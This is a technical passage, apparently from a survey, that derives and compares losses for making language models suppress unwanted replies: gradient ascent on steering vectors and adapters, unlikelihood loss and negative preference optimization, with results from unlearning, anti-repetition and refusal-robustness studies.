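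The same idealised model puts a price on small amounts of steering. For a strength $\alpha$ near zero, the cross-entropy on ordinary text rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2 \times (\text{average variance of the logit shifts}),$$

where the shifts are the changes that one unit of strength makes to the tokens' logits. There is no term in $\alpha$ itself, because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 1, a strength of 0.1 costs about 0.005 and a strength of 0.2 costs four times as much. A little suppression is therefore almost free, but gradient ascent has no reason to stop there.

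### Vectors at earlier layers

Most people steer at a middle layer. The gradient then picks up one more factor, the Jacobian $J$, which is the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the activation at the chosen layer:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_u}{\partial v} = J^{\top}\Big(r_u - \sum_k p_k\, r_k\Big).$$

Attention lets each position read from earlier ones, so with a vector at every position, $J$ becomes a sum of such matrices, one for the current position and one for each earlier position.

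$J$ depends on the prompt, so a single vector can be somewhat selective. The later layers may turn the same added $v$ into a large change after a question about Carmen Montenegro and a small one after a question about archives. Since $v$ is the same for every prompt, this selectivity has to come from differences that the frozen layers already compute. $J$ also changes as $v$ grows, so a direction that is selective when $v$ is short may not stay selective.

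*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses a Jacobian of this kind, from a layer's activations to the logits, to bound how far a steering vector can move the output distribution. Such a bound would be a natural way to limit gradient ascent, but it has to be imposed separately from the loss.

### What normalization changes

Real transformers rescale the final activation before the output layer. A common form, RMSNorm, keeps the direction of the activation and fixes its length:

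$$N(x) = \sqrt{d}\; g \odot \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $g$ is a list of learned scaling factors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If $v$ is ten times as long as the rest of the activation, the sum points within six degrees of $v$ on any prompt, so the normalized activation barely depends on the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if a steering vector is added at any layer of a standard transformer, the model's output stops depending on the prompt as the vector's scale $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The residual stream carries the vector to the end of the model. Each later layer normalizes its input, so the layers' own contributions stay bounded however long the vector becomes. The logits therefore approach those that the normalized vector would produce alone.

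The model therefore also predicts the same next-token distribution at every position. It repeats one token forever if it always picks the most likely one, and draws every token from that same distribution if it samples. This explains repeated tokens more directly than a gradual build-up of common words such as "the" does, but it applies only to vectors added at every position. The proof assumes the vector grows in a fixed direction, whereas gradient ascent also changes its direction. The limit depends only on the final direction, so the argument still holds for a trained vector that has grown long enough.

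Taimeskhanov and colleagues also measured this on steering vectors in eleven language models. Each vector was the average activation on texts that show a concept, such as joy or evil, minus the average on other texts. As the theory predicts, the cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at large strengths. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens for "evil" included "horrifying", "destruction" and "deadly". For some layers and concepts, a hyphen or a full stop became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the output degenerated.

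Normalization inside the network can also weaken a trained vector. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. The researchers trained new vectors at each step between layers 24 and 25, and performance recovered once they inserted the vector after layer 25's input normalization, which had been weakening it.

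### A floor, far below normal text

The same equations give gradient ascent on a steering vector a lowest possible loss. (This is a derivation, and no experiment here tests it.) The normalized activation has a limited length and the output rows are frozen, so the gap between the unwanted token's logit and any other logit cannot exceed

$$G = \sqrt{d}\; \max_j \lVert g \odot (r_j - r_u) \rVert.$$

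With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, the log-probability of the unwanted token cannot fall below about $-(G + \log V)$. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and 128,000 tokens, if the largest difference between rows has length 1 after scaling, $G$ is 64 and the log-probability cannot fall below about −76. Uniform guessing would give the token a log-probability of −11.8. The loss therefore has a floor, but a vector that brings the loss near it has usually moved almost all of the probability to one other token.

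LayerNorm, an older form of normalization, also subtracts the activation's mean and adds a learned constant. The bound changes in size but remains finite.

Google's Gemma 2 models have a second limit, because they pass each final logit through $30\tanh(z/30)$. No two logits can differ by more than 60, so with about 256,000 tokens no log-probability can fall below about −72.5. This cap is applied after all the weights, so it would hold even if training changed every one of them. Training could loosen the limit from normalization by enlarging the output rows or the scaling factors. Neither limit helps much in practice, because the text becomes unusable long before the loss reaches it.

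Normalization also affects how fast the vector grows. At a single position, with the vector added at the last layer, lengthening $h+v$ doesn't change the normalized activation, so the gradient is always perpendicular to $h+v$ and shrinks in proportion to $1/\lVert h+v \rVert$. Very small steps of plain gradient descent would mostly rotate the activation, but larger steps also lengthen it, because a perpendicular step always increases the distance from the origin.

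Adam, the optimiser that most of these experiments use, largely cancels the shrinking by rescaling each entry's step. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains its vectors with a learning rate of 0.04, so an entry whose gradient kept the same sign for 1,000 steps would move by about 40. Whether a vector grows large enough to overwhelm the prompt therefore depends heavily on the optimiser and on when training stops.

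### Trained steering vectors in practice

Steering vectors can damage a model badly even when their training loss has a floor. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trained vectors to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a model's answers. Some vectors acted on every token of the prompt and the answer, and others on only four prompt tokens. The steered models then answered school-level maths problems from tinyGSM8K, a shortened benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 50 concepts, for vectors trained with the ordinary language-modelling loss. The last column is for models given a written instruction to include the concept instead of a vector.

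| Model | No steering | Vector on every token | Vector on four prompt tokens | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 79.0 | 10.7 | 50.5 | 61.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.0 | 8.6 | 68.4 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0 | 6.6 | 78.2 | 93.4 |

Part of the drop comes from the task itself, since mentioning a bridge distracts from solving a sum. But the written instruction lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by fewer than four points, while the vector on every token lowered it by 90. Vectors on every token that were trained on preference pairs did even worse on the two Gemma models, at 5.6 and 4.2 percent, and about the same on Qwen2.5-32B, at 6.9 percent. Running the full-sequence vectors at 80 and 50 percent of their trained strength did not resolve the conflict between keeping the model capable and keeping the concept in place under prompts meant to suppress it.

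The advantage of the prompt-only vectors fits the normalization argument. They change the activations of generated tokens only indirectly, through attention to the altered prompt, so the model never reaches the state where every position produces the same output. These measurements used steering vectors that promote a concept. Gradient ascent on an unwanted reply might do more damage, because its loss keeps rewarding a longer vector after the model has stopped producing the reply.

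### Plain LoRA forgets too little or loses ability

A rank-one adapter adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input, so it is in effect a steering vector with an adjustable strength. Adapters of higher rank add several such vectors. Because the strengths can be close to zero on unrelated prompts, an adapter can in principle suppress a reply in one context and leave other contexts alone.

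*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* tested the expectation that an adapter's low rank would stabilise unlearning. It trained GPT-Neo-125M to forget 32 sequences from a benchmark of extractable training data, using gradient ascent on those sequences and a retain term on other text to preserve the model's abilities. With a plain LoRA adapter, the model did not forget enough within 20 passes over the data. More passes or a higher learning rate made it forget, but its reasoning and dialogue scores fell sharply.

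The pattern held for larger models. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran et al., 2025) reprints the scores for three sizes of GPT-Neo, measured after the models had become unlikely to reproduce the passages. Reasoning is scored by accuracy in percent and dialogue by F1. Perplexity is measured on general text, and lower is better.

| Model | Training | Reasoning | Dialogue | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
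| 125M | Before unlearning | 43.4 | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| | All weights | 42.4 | 5.9 | 54.2 |
| | LoRA | 40.8 | 2.5 | 129.4 |
| 1.3B | Before unlearning | 49.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| | All weights | 48.4 | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| | LoRA | 45.0 | 9.7 | 31.8 |
| 2.7B | Before unlearning | 52.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| | All weights | 51.8 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| | LoRA | 45.9 | 6.7 | 61.1 |

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* attributes the result to a lack of plasticity, meaning that the adapter has too little freedom to learn the change. Plausibly, an adapter with only a few directions has to move further along each of them to suppress 32 different passages, which also affects other text that uses those directions. If so, a single steering vector should do even worse, since it has only one direction and doesn't change with the input.

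### Growing weights and bounded adapters

Garg and colleagues blame the instability on weights that grow without limit. Their lemma starts from the gap $m$ between the unwanted token's logit and the highest other logit. The cross-entropy $L$ on the unwanted token satisfies

$$m \;\le\; L \;\le\; \log(1 + C e^{m}),$$

where $C$ is the number of possible outputs. If gradient ascent drives $L$ to infinity, $m$ must go to infinity too, and so must the size of the logits.

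Their theorem shows what this means for the last layer, which computes the logits as $z = W_L a$ from weights $W_L$ and activations $a$, so $\lVert z \rVert \le \lVert W_L \rVert \lVert a \rVert$. If the activations stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit for the logits to do so. If the activations are unbounded, the gradient on the last layer's weights must become arbitrarily large at some steps, because it is the product of the activation and an error vector that does not shrink to zero under gradient ascent. A second theorem shows that the gradients on earlier layers also diverge, under further conditions on how well those layers transmit the signal.

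The theorem assumes that the loss goes to infinity, and it applies to a plain feedforward network with a trainable last layer. In a transformer with a frozen output layer, both factors on the right side of the same inequality are bounded, so the logits are bounded and the loss has a floor. This is true for both a steering vector and an adapter on an inner layer. The adapter's weights may still grow very large, but the logits stay within the bound.

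Garg and colleagues trained rank-four adapters on Phi-1.5 to forget 10 percent of TOFU's authors, using a loss that included a retain term. Over 1,000 steps, the gradient norm reached about 100,000. The norm of the adapters in the feedforward layers grew to 280 times its initial value, while the norm of those in the attention layers grew much less.

Their remedy is to pass the adapter's weight change through a bounded function. An ordinary adapter adds the product of its two thin matrices, $AB^{\top}$. The new version adds $\sin(\omega AB^{\top})$ or $\tanh(AB^{\top})$, applied to each entry, so no entry can change by more than 1. The loss is still gradient ascent with a retain term. The gradient norm stayed between 10 and 100 with the sine and $\omega = 100$, and levelled off between 1,000 and 10,000 with tanh. ReLU, which has no upper bound, gave erratic spikes and a model utility of 0.02.

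The table gives the TOFU scores, including word overlap with the true answers.

| Training | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Plain LoRA | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Tanh adapter | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Sine adapter | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.91 |

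Plain LoRA lost half of its overlap on the authors it should have remembered and hardly any on those it should have forgotten.

There are reasons to doubt the sine adapter's high scores. Five runs of what appears to be the same experiment averaged a forget quality of 0.72, well below the headline 0.94. The average truth ratio on the forgotten authors was 0.48, exactly as before unlearning, while the model that never saw those authors had 0.63. A forget quality near 1 is hard to reconcile with average truth ratios that far apart. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the text gives a forget quality of 0.85 to 0.92, but the table gives 0.42 to 0.48. The gradient and weight curves are the stronger evidence because they don't depend on this metric.

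It is also unclear whether the bound makes the sine adapter forget so well. Garg and colleagues tried values of $\omega$ from 1 to 300, and forget quality kept rising until it levelled off at about 100. The bound was the same throughout, because a sine always lies between −1 and 1, but the rank changed. Taking the sine of each entry turns a low-rank matrix into a high-rank one, and the rank grows with $\omega$. The improvement may therefore come largely from the adapter's greater freedom, which would agree with the diagnosis that plain LoRA lacks plasticity.

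### Limiting how much probability can move

Another way to prevent collapse is to limit the change in the model's output directly. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) trained a weight adapter that moves a model's internal representations along an axis from honest to dishonest, in one direction at a setting of +1 and in the opposite direction at −1. The loss on the representations sets the direction, and a separate penalty keeps the output coherent.

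The penalty uses total variation, which is the share of probability that has moved between tokens:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \lvert p(y) - p_{\text{ref}}(y) \rvert,$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the unsteered model. Each position has a budget of $0.3\sqrt{H + 0.1}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the unsteered model's prediction. Where that model is certain of the next token, about 9 percent of the probability can move without penalty. Where the entropy is 1, the budget is 31 percent. Beyond the budget the penalty rises steeply. Clark also combines the positions in a way that gives the worst ones the most weight, so that the adapter cannot hide one incoherent token among many good ones.

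Without this penalty, Gemma-3-1B's steering score fell from 21.4 to 5.2, averaged over three random seeds. The score counts answers to moral dilemmas that flip in the intended direction, subtracts those that flip the wrong way, and deducts further for changed answers to unrelated questions. It doesn't measure fluency, so the drop is only indirect evidence that the model became incoherent. In an appendix on failed attempts, Clark also reports that preference losses applied to the hidden states collapsed the outputs. Clark attributes this to the missing coherence constraint and to the losses pushing in only one direction, but gives no fluency scores for those runs. Both results come from adapters and representation losses, not from gradient ascent on text.

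Clark argues that the limit also bounds the rise in perplexity, because a small total variation implies a small change in log-probabilities. This implication fails for unlikely tokens. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to $10^{-30}$, the total variation can be only about 0.01, but the token's log-probability drops by about 64. Under such a limit, gradient ascent could still keep lowering the probability of a token that was already rare, and the loss would keep improving as it did.

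On the unwanted prompt, the limit would work against suppression. In the toy vocabulary, the entropy of 0.52 gives a budget of 0.24. The penalty would therefore begin once the probability of "Historical" fell from 0.84 to below 0.60. A developer using the limit for suppression would have to apply it to other prompts and exempt the unwanted reply.

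## Unlikelihood loss

Unlikelihood loss suppresses a token by making it more probable that the model will choose any other token. If the unwanted token $u$ has probability $p_u$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log(1-p_u).$$

The loss is large when the model is almost certain to produce the token and approaches zero as the token's probability does. It is therefore bounded below, unlike the gradient-ascent loss, and its gradient shrinks as training succeeds.

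### A push equal to the token's probability

The derivative of $-\log(1-p_u)$ with respect to $p_u$ is $1/(1-p_u)$. The derivative of $p_u$ is $p_u(1-p_u)$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_u p_v$ with respect to the logit of another token $v$. Multiplying gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} p_u & \text{if } v = u,\\[4pt] -\,p_u\,\dfrac{p_v}{1-p_u} & \text{if } v \neq u. \end{cases}$$

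The size of the gradient on the unwanted token's logit equals the token's probability. The other logits together rise by as much as this one falls, and the rise is split in proportion to their probabilities. In the toy vocabulary, the first step lowers "Historical" in proportion to 0.84 and raises "Romance" and "Crime" in proportion to 0.62 and 0.23. With gradient ascent, the figures were 0.16, 0.11 and 0.04.

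The unlikelihood gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $p_u/(1-p_u)$, so every figure is about 5.4 times as large. This factor is above 1 while the token's probability is above 0.5, and it falls to about 0.01 by the time the probability reaches 0.01.

In the one-logit example from the section on gradient ascent, the unlikelihood loss gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z - e^{-z} = z_0 - e^{-z_0} - t.$$

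| Time | Logit, gradient ascent | Probability | Logit, unlikelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| 20 | −8.8 | 0.00015 | −2.7 | 0.06 |
| 50 | −38.8 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | −3.8 | 0.022 |
| 100 | −88.8 | about 10⁻³⁹ | −4.5 | 0.011 |

At time 100 the loss is 0.011, so it can fall by at most another 0.011. The logit, however, has no lower bound. Once $z$ is well below zero, $e^{-z}$ is approximately $t$, so the logit is approximately $-\log t$ and the probability approximately $1/t$. Each tenfold increase in training time lowers the logit by another 2.3, so at time 1,000 it is −6.9.

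The slow drift makes it much easier to decide when to stop. Both losses bring the token to a probability of 0.1 at time 13.3, but it stays between 0.05 and 0.15 for only 1.3 units of time under gradient ascent, compared with 14.5 under unlikelihood loss. Unlikelihood loss also works better when tokens start at different probabilities. By time 13.3, it brings three tokens that start at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 to 0.08, 0.10 and 0.13. Under gradient ascent, the same tokens are at about five in a million, 0.10 and 0.99.

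Real training will drift somewhat faster than this if it uses Adam, because Adam's rescaling partly compensates for the loss's shrinking gradient.

Less drift also does less damage to the model's answers to other prompts. In the earlier example of two overlapping prompts, the second prompt's correct answer still has a probability of 0.87 at time 100, compared with 0.09 under gradient ascent.

Unlikelihood loss helps a steering vector at the last layer less, because it changes only the size of the gradient, not its direction. It limits how large the vector grows but doesn't make it more selective. By time 100 the logit of "Historical" has fallen by 6.7. If the vector lowers it by that much on every prompt, the probability of "Historical" falls from 0.95 to 0.02 for the user who asks who looks after a town's archives.

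### Origin in repetitive text

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) originally introduced unlikelihood loss to reduce repetition, in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*. The models they studied repeated sentences such as "We're going to crash" when always choosing the most likely next word. They attributed this to the ordinary training objective, which rewards a model for giving the true next word a high probability but puts little weight on which word the model ranks highest.

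Their token-level version adds an unlikelihood term to ordinary training at every position:

$$-\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big).$$

The set $C_t$ contains all the words that have already appeared in the passage, except the true next word $x_t$. These are the words a repetitive model would wrongly choose, and many are common words that such models overuse. The weight $\alpha$ varies between tasks and datasets, according to *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023).

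The token-level version trains only on human text, whereas repetition appears in text that the model writes itself. The sequence-level version therefore lets the model continue a passage and penalises each token in a repeated phrase. Despite its name, it still adds up losses on single tokens. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model for 1,500 updates, about half of them sequence-level and the rest continuing the original token-level training.

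They trained a 16-layer transformer on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia, then had it write 100-word continuations of 50-word passages. Repetition in the table is the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that duplicate an earlier sequence. Greedy search always takes the most likely next word, while beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one.

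| Training | Repetition, greedy search | Repetition, beam search | Distinct words, greedy search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.442 | 0.523 | 10,800 | 25.6 |
| Token-level | 0.283 | 0.336 | 13,200 | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level | 0.137 | 0.019 | 13,100 | 25.4 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.013 | 15,400 | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.006 | – | 19,800 | – |

Crowdworkers preferred the version with both losses to the ordinary model in 82 percent of comparisons. They preferred it in only 59 percent of comparisons against an ordinary model that used nucleus sampling, which draws words at random from the most probable ones, and this preference was not statistically significant. Language researchers preferred it in 83 percent, but made only 36 comparisons.

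Sequence-level fine-tuning also reduced repetition in GPT-2, from 0.506 to 0.042. It lowered perplexity from 20.8 to 18.5, although ordinary fine-tuning on the same data would have lowered it to 15.8. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) added reinforcement learning to the method.

### One loss per token or one for the whole reply

To suppress a whole reply, one can either sum $-\log(1-p_t)$ over its tokens or multiply the token probabilities to get the reply's probability $P$ and use the single loss $-\log(1-P)$. The two losses are identical for a one-token reply but very different for a long one.

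Take a reply of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. The model would produce it word for word under greedy search. Yet $P$ is $0.9^{50}$, or 0.005, so the single loss is already close to zero. The push of the single loss on each token's logit is

$$\frac{P}{1-P}\,(1-p_t),$$

which here is about 0.0005. The sum of token losses pushes each logit with a force of 0.9, more than 1,700 times as hard. Even if the model were certain of every token, the single loss would push each of the 50 logits with a force of no more than 0.02.

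For short replies, the single loss has the advantage of concentrating on the least certain word, since making one word improbable is enough to make the whole reply improbable. Suppose a reply has five ordinary words, each with probability 0.98, and "Historical" with probability 0.84. The sum of token losses pushes every word with a force of at least 0.84. The single loss pushes "Historical" with a force of 0.50 and each of the others with only 0.06, although the least certain word may not always be the sensitive one.

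### Latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the unlikelihood loss to make chat models refuse harmful requests. Their refusal training had a "toward" term, which made a refusal more likely, and an "away" term, $-\log(1-P(\text{harmful completion}))$. They also used ordinary conversations, either training on them directly or penalising drift from the original model on them.

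Latent adversarial training makes refusing harder for the model. Before each update, an optimiser looks for small changes to the model's activations on the prompt that bring out the harmful reply. The model then has to refuse despite those changes. The optimiser uses the same refusal loss with the harmful and harmless replies swapped, so in effect it trains these temporary changes away from the refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues cap the size of the changes.

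They then attacked the trained models. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. PAIR is an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Llama-3-8B and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The model in the last row also received adversarial training on its input embeddings.

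| Model | Prefill | PAIR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8 | 8.9 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 13.5 | 14.3 | 63.9 |
| Refusal training with adversarial training | 6.8 | 3.3 | 61.3 |

Refusal training on its own sharply reduced the success of prefill attacks without reducing general knowledge, although PAIR succeeded more often than before. Because the training combined several losses, we can't tell from these results how much the away term contributed. Its formula applies to the whole completion. Taken literally, it would produce almost no gradient on a long harmful answer, and most of the training signal would come from the toward term. An implementation that sums token losses would produce a much larger gradient from the away term.

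### A steering vector trained on one caption

In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) applied unlikelihood loss directly to a steering vector. They wanted to stop vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from describing things that aren't in the picture. They trained one vector of 4,096 numbers on a single example and added it to the activations of the image tokens at one layer.

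The loss on the unwanted caption sums $-\log(1-p)$ over its tokens. A second term raises the probability of a better caption, and both terms include a penalty on the vector's distance from a fixed anchor. To compute the anchor, Shi and colleagues generate a new image from the model's own caption and take a weighted difference between the embeddings of the original and new images. The anchor therefore limits the vector, which unlikelihood loss alone does not do.

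In a preliminary trial, steering the model on 500 images with a vector from one other randomly chosen image reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 53.0 percent to 51.4 percent. The result varied by 3.1 points, about twice the improvement, so some choices of image probably made the model worse. Using a separate vector for each image reduced the share to 47.8 percent. The captions still mentioned about 80 percent of the objects in the images, compared with 81 percent before steering.

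Shi and colleagues then replaced the randomly chosen training example with one on which the model's answers varied most. They report consistent improvements for the full method, but it combines unlikelihood loss with the second caption and the anchor, so the gains can't be credited to the loss alone.

### The strongest push falls on predictable words

In an example from Shi and colleagues, the unwanted caption describes "a giraffe and an adult ostrich together on a field with some rocks", while the better caption mentions only giraffes. The ostrich is probably the mistake, but the loss also trains the vector away from "giraffe", "field" and "with some".

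Gradient ascent and unlikelihood loss both penalize common words, but unlikelihood loss penalizes them first. In the sentence about Carmen Montenegro, "of" is almost certain after "in the genre". If its probability is 0.99, unlikelihood loss pushes it down with a force of 0.99 and "Historical" with a force of 0.84, while gradient ascent would push them down with forces of 0.01 and 0.16. The difference matters because Zhai and colleagues count about three-quarters of the tokens in TOFU's forget sets as carrying no sensitive information.

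Unlikelihood loss also doesn't account for how likely a word ought to be. A model never trained on text about Carmen Montenegro would still give "of" a probability of about 0.99 in that position, so that probability should not change. With enough training, however, the loss makes "of" as improbable as "Historical". In the one-logit example, tokens that start at probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 all end up near 0.01 by time 100.

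An experiment in the appendix of Welleck and colleagues' paper suggests a drawback of unlikelihood loss. They let a model write continuations and penalised a random selection of its words, whether or not they were repetitions. Half of the updates were still ordinary training.

| Share of words penalised | Repetition, greedy search | Distinct words, greedy search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.429 | 10,600 | 24.6 |
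| 10 percent | 0.253 | 9,900 | 24.3 |
| 90 percent | 0.434 | 5,300 | 26.5 |

Penalising nearly every word halved the number of distinct words the model produced under greedy search and left its text as repetitive as before, while perplexity on human text rose by only two points. Under beam search, the penalised model repeated itself less and used more distinct words than the ordinary model. Welleck and colleagues did not explain the difference.

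Penalising only the sensitive tokens can make the unwanted material easier to relearn than penalising whole documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text from which they had removed medical documents, and occasionally took a gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in later fine-tuning to match a model trained on the unfiltered text. Models trained against whole documents needed about 3.05 times as much as models with filtering alone. When the ascent covered only tokens that a classifier had labelled medical, they needed 2.4 to 2.9 times as much, but the training did less damage to biology, a neighbouring subject. Errors in the labels may explain part of the gap.

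### No replacement for the lost token

Welleck and colleagues' original method always paired the unlikelihood term with an ordinary training term for the true next word. When the goal is to suppress a reply, there is no true next word to train toward, because the next word in the text is the one to remove.

The lost probability then goes to the same competing tokens as under gradient ascent if training can move all the logits freely, because the two gradients differ only in size. The model no longer outputs that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, but it now outputs with fairly high probability that she writes romance. Similarly, a model trained not to output a stranger's home address might output someone else's.

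Sheshadri and colleagues deal with this by training toward a refusal, and Shi and colleagues toward a better caption. Both methods need a good answer for every bad one, so unwanted text alone is not enough to train on.

Specifying a replacement doesn't always help, however. Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent with six other suppression losses, not including unlikelihood loss, in a model of 113 million parameters. Four of the six trained the model toward a particular distribution, such as the predictions of a smaller model that had only seen the filtered text. When general ability fell by the same amount, gradient ascent made medical knowledge harder to relearn than any of these four did. It also beat a truncated form of ascent that stops lowering a token's probability once it is below that of a uniform guess. Of the losses compared, truncated ascent is the closest to one whose gradient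 fades as the token becomes less likely.

Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ordinary pretraining had already taught the model what to predict elsewhere, so prescribing an answer on medical text only added unnecessary assumptions. Their main runs took 50 steps of ordinary training for every step of ascent. A steering vector trained on one unwanted reply gets no ordinary text unless the engineer adds it. The comparison also used a single fine-tuning seed, and it measured how hard the knowledge was to relearn, not whether a model stays fluent when asked about the suppressed subject.

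## Negative preference optimization and its variants

Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies every gradient-ascent step by a weight that shrinks as the unwanted reply becomes less likely than it was before training. This gives the loss a floor and greatly slows the drift. How much it helps depends largely on the length of the reply and whether training also includes text to keep.

### Dropping the preferred answer

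NPO comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training on human preferences without the separate reward model that RLHF normally needs. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one and a rejected one. For each answer, let $r$ be its current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, which is the model before training. The loss for one pair is

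$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sigma\big(\beta \log r_w - \beta \log r_l\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r_w$ belongs to the preferred answer and $r_l$ to the rejected one. The positive number $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, sets how soon the loss levels off. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, compared with where both started. (A method called BiPO trains steering vectors with a loss of this kind.)

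In unlearning there is usually only a bad answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the term for the preferred answer and double what remains:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma(-\beta \log r) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big).$$

Dropping the term is the same as assuming that the probability of some preferred reply doesn't change, so $r_w = 1$ and its logarithm is zero. As the unwanted reply becomes less likely, $r$ and the loss both approach zero.

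The reference model is a second copy of the whole model, but NPO uses only one number from it for each unwanted reply. With a steering vector, the engineer can run the model once without the vector and store these numbers.

### A weight that fades

The derivative of the NPO loss with respect to $\log r$ is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The reference probability is fixed, so $\log r$ has the same gradient as the reply's log-probability, and

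$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\;\nabla \log p(y \mid x).$$

The second factor is the gradient-ascent gradient. At the start of training $r$ is 1, and the doubling makes the weight 1 as well, so NPO's first step is identical to a gradient-ascent step. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to 0.67 when the reply is half as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.18 when it is a tenth as likely.

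A very small $\beta$ turns NPO back into gradient ascent. Write $R$ for $\log r$, so that $r^\beta = e^{\beta R}$, which is about $1 + \beta R$ when $\beta$ is small. Then

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+r^\beta\big) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 \;=\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{\beta R}}{2} \;\approx\; \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta R}{2} \;=\; R.$$

As $\beta$ goes to zero, the approximation becomes exact and the weight tends to 1 for any $r$. $R$ is the gradient-ascent loss minus a constant. The subtracted term, $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2$, is the NPO loss at the start of training, and therefore the most that training can reduce it. This term is 1.4 at $\beta = 1$ and 139 at $\beta = 0.01$, so for small $\beta$ the loss still has a lower bound, but one far below its starting value.

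The earlier example with a single adjustable logit shows the effect. The unwanted token starts at a probability of 0.9, and the table lists its logit over time.

| Time | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | NPO, $\beta = 1$ | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.8 |
| 20 | −8.8 | −7.1 | −2.4 | −2.7 |
| 50 | −38.8 | −19.3 | −4.3 | −3.8 |
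| 100 | −88.8 | −27.8 | −5.2 | −4.5 |

The token's probability ends at about 0.005 with $\beta = 1$ and about one in a trillion with $\beta = 0.1$, although both runs minimise a bounded loss. For the second prompt from the overlap example, the probability of the correct answer also starts at 0.9. By time 100 it has fallen to 0.86 with $\beta = 1$, 0.67 with $\beta = 0.1$, and 0.09 under gradient ascent.

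When a single token's probability $p$ is far below its reference probability $p_{\text{ref}}$, the gradient of the NPO loss with $\beta = 1$ on the token's logit shrinks in proportion to $p$, as it does for unlikelihood loss. Its magnitude is approximately $2p/p_{\text{ref}}$ for NPO and $p$ for unlikelihood. If the reference probability is 0.9, the NPO gradient is about 2.2 times as large.

They differ more at the start. Because NPO begins as gradient ascent, it is also slow at first on tokens the model has memorised. The next table shows three tokens when the probability of the middle one reaches 0.1. This takes 13.3 units of time under gradient ascent and unlikelihood, and 18.6 under NPO with $\beta = 1$.

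| Starting probability | Gradient ascent | NPO | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000005 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

With NPO, the first token's probability doesn't fall nearly as far as it does with gradient ascent, but the third token's probability hardly changes and is still 0.78 at time 100.

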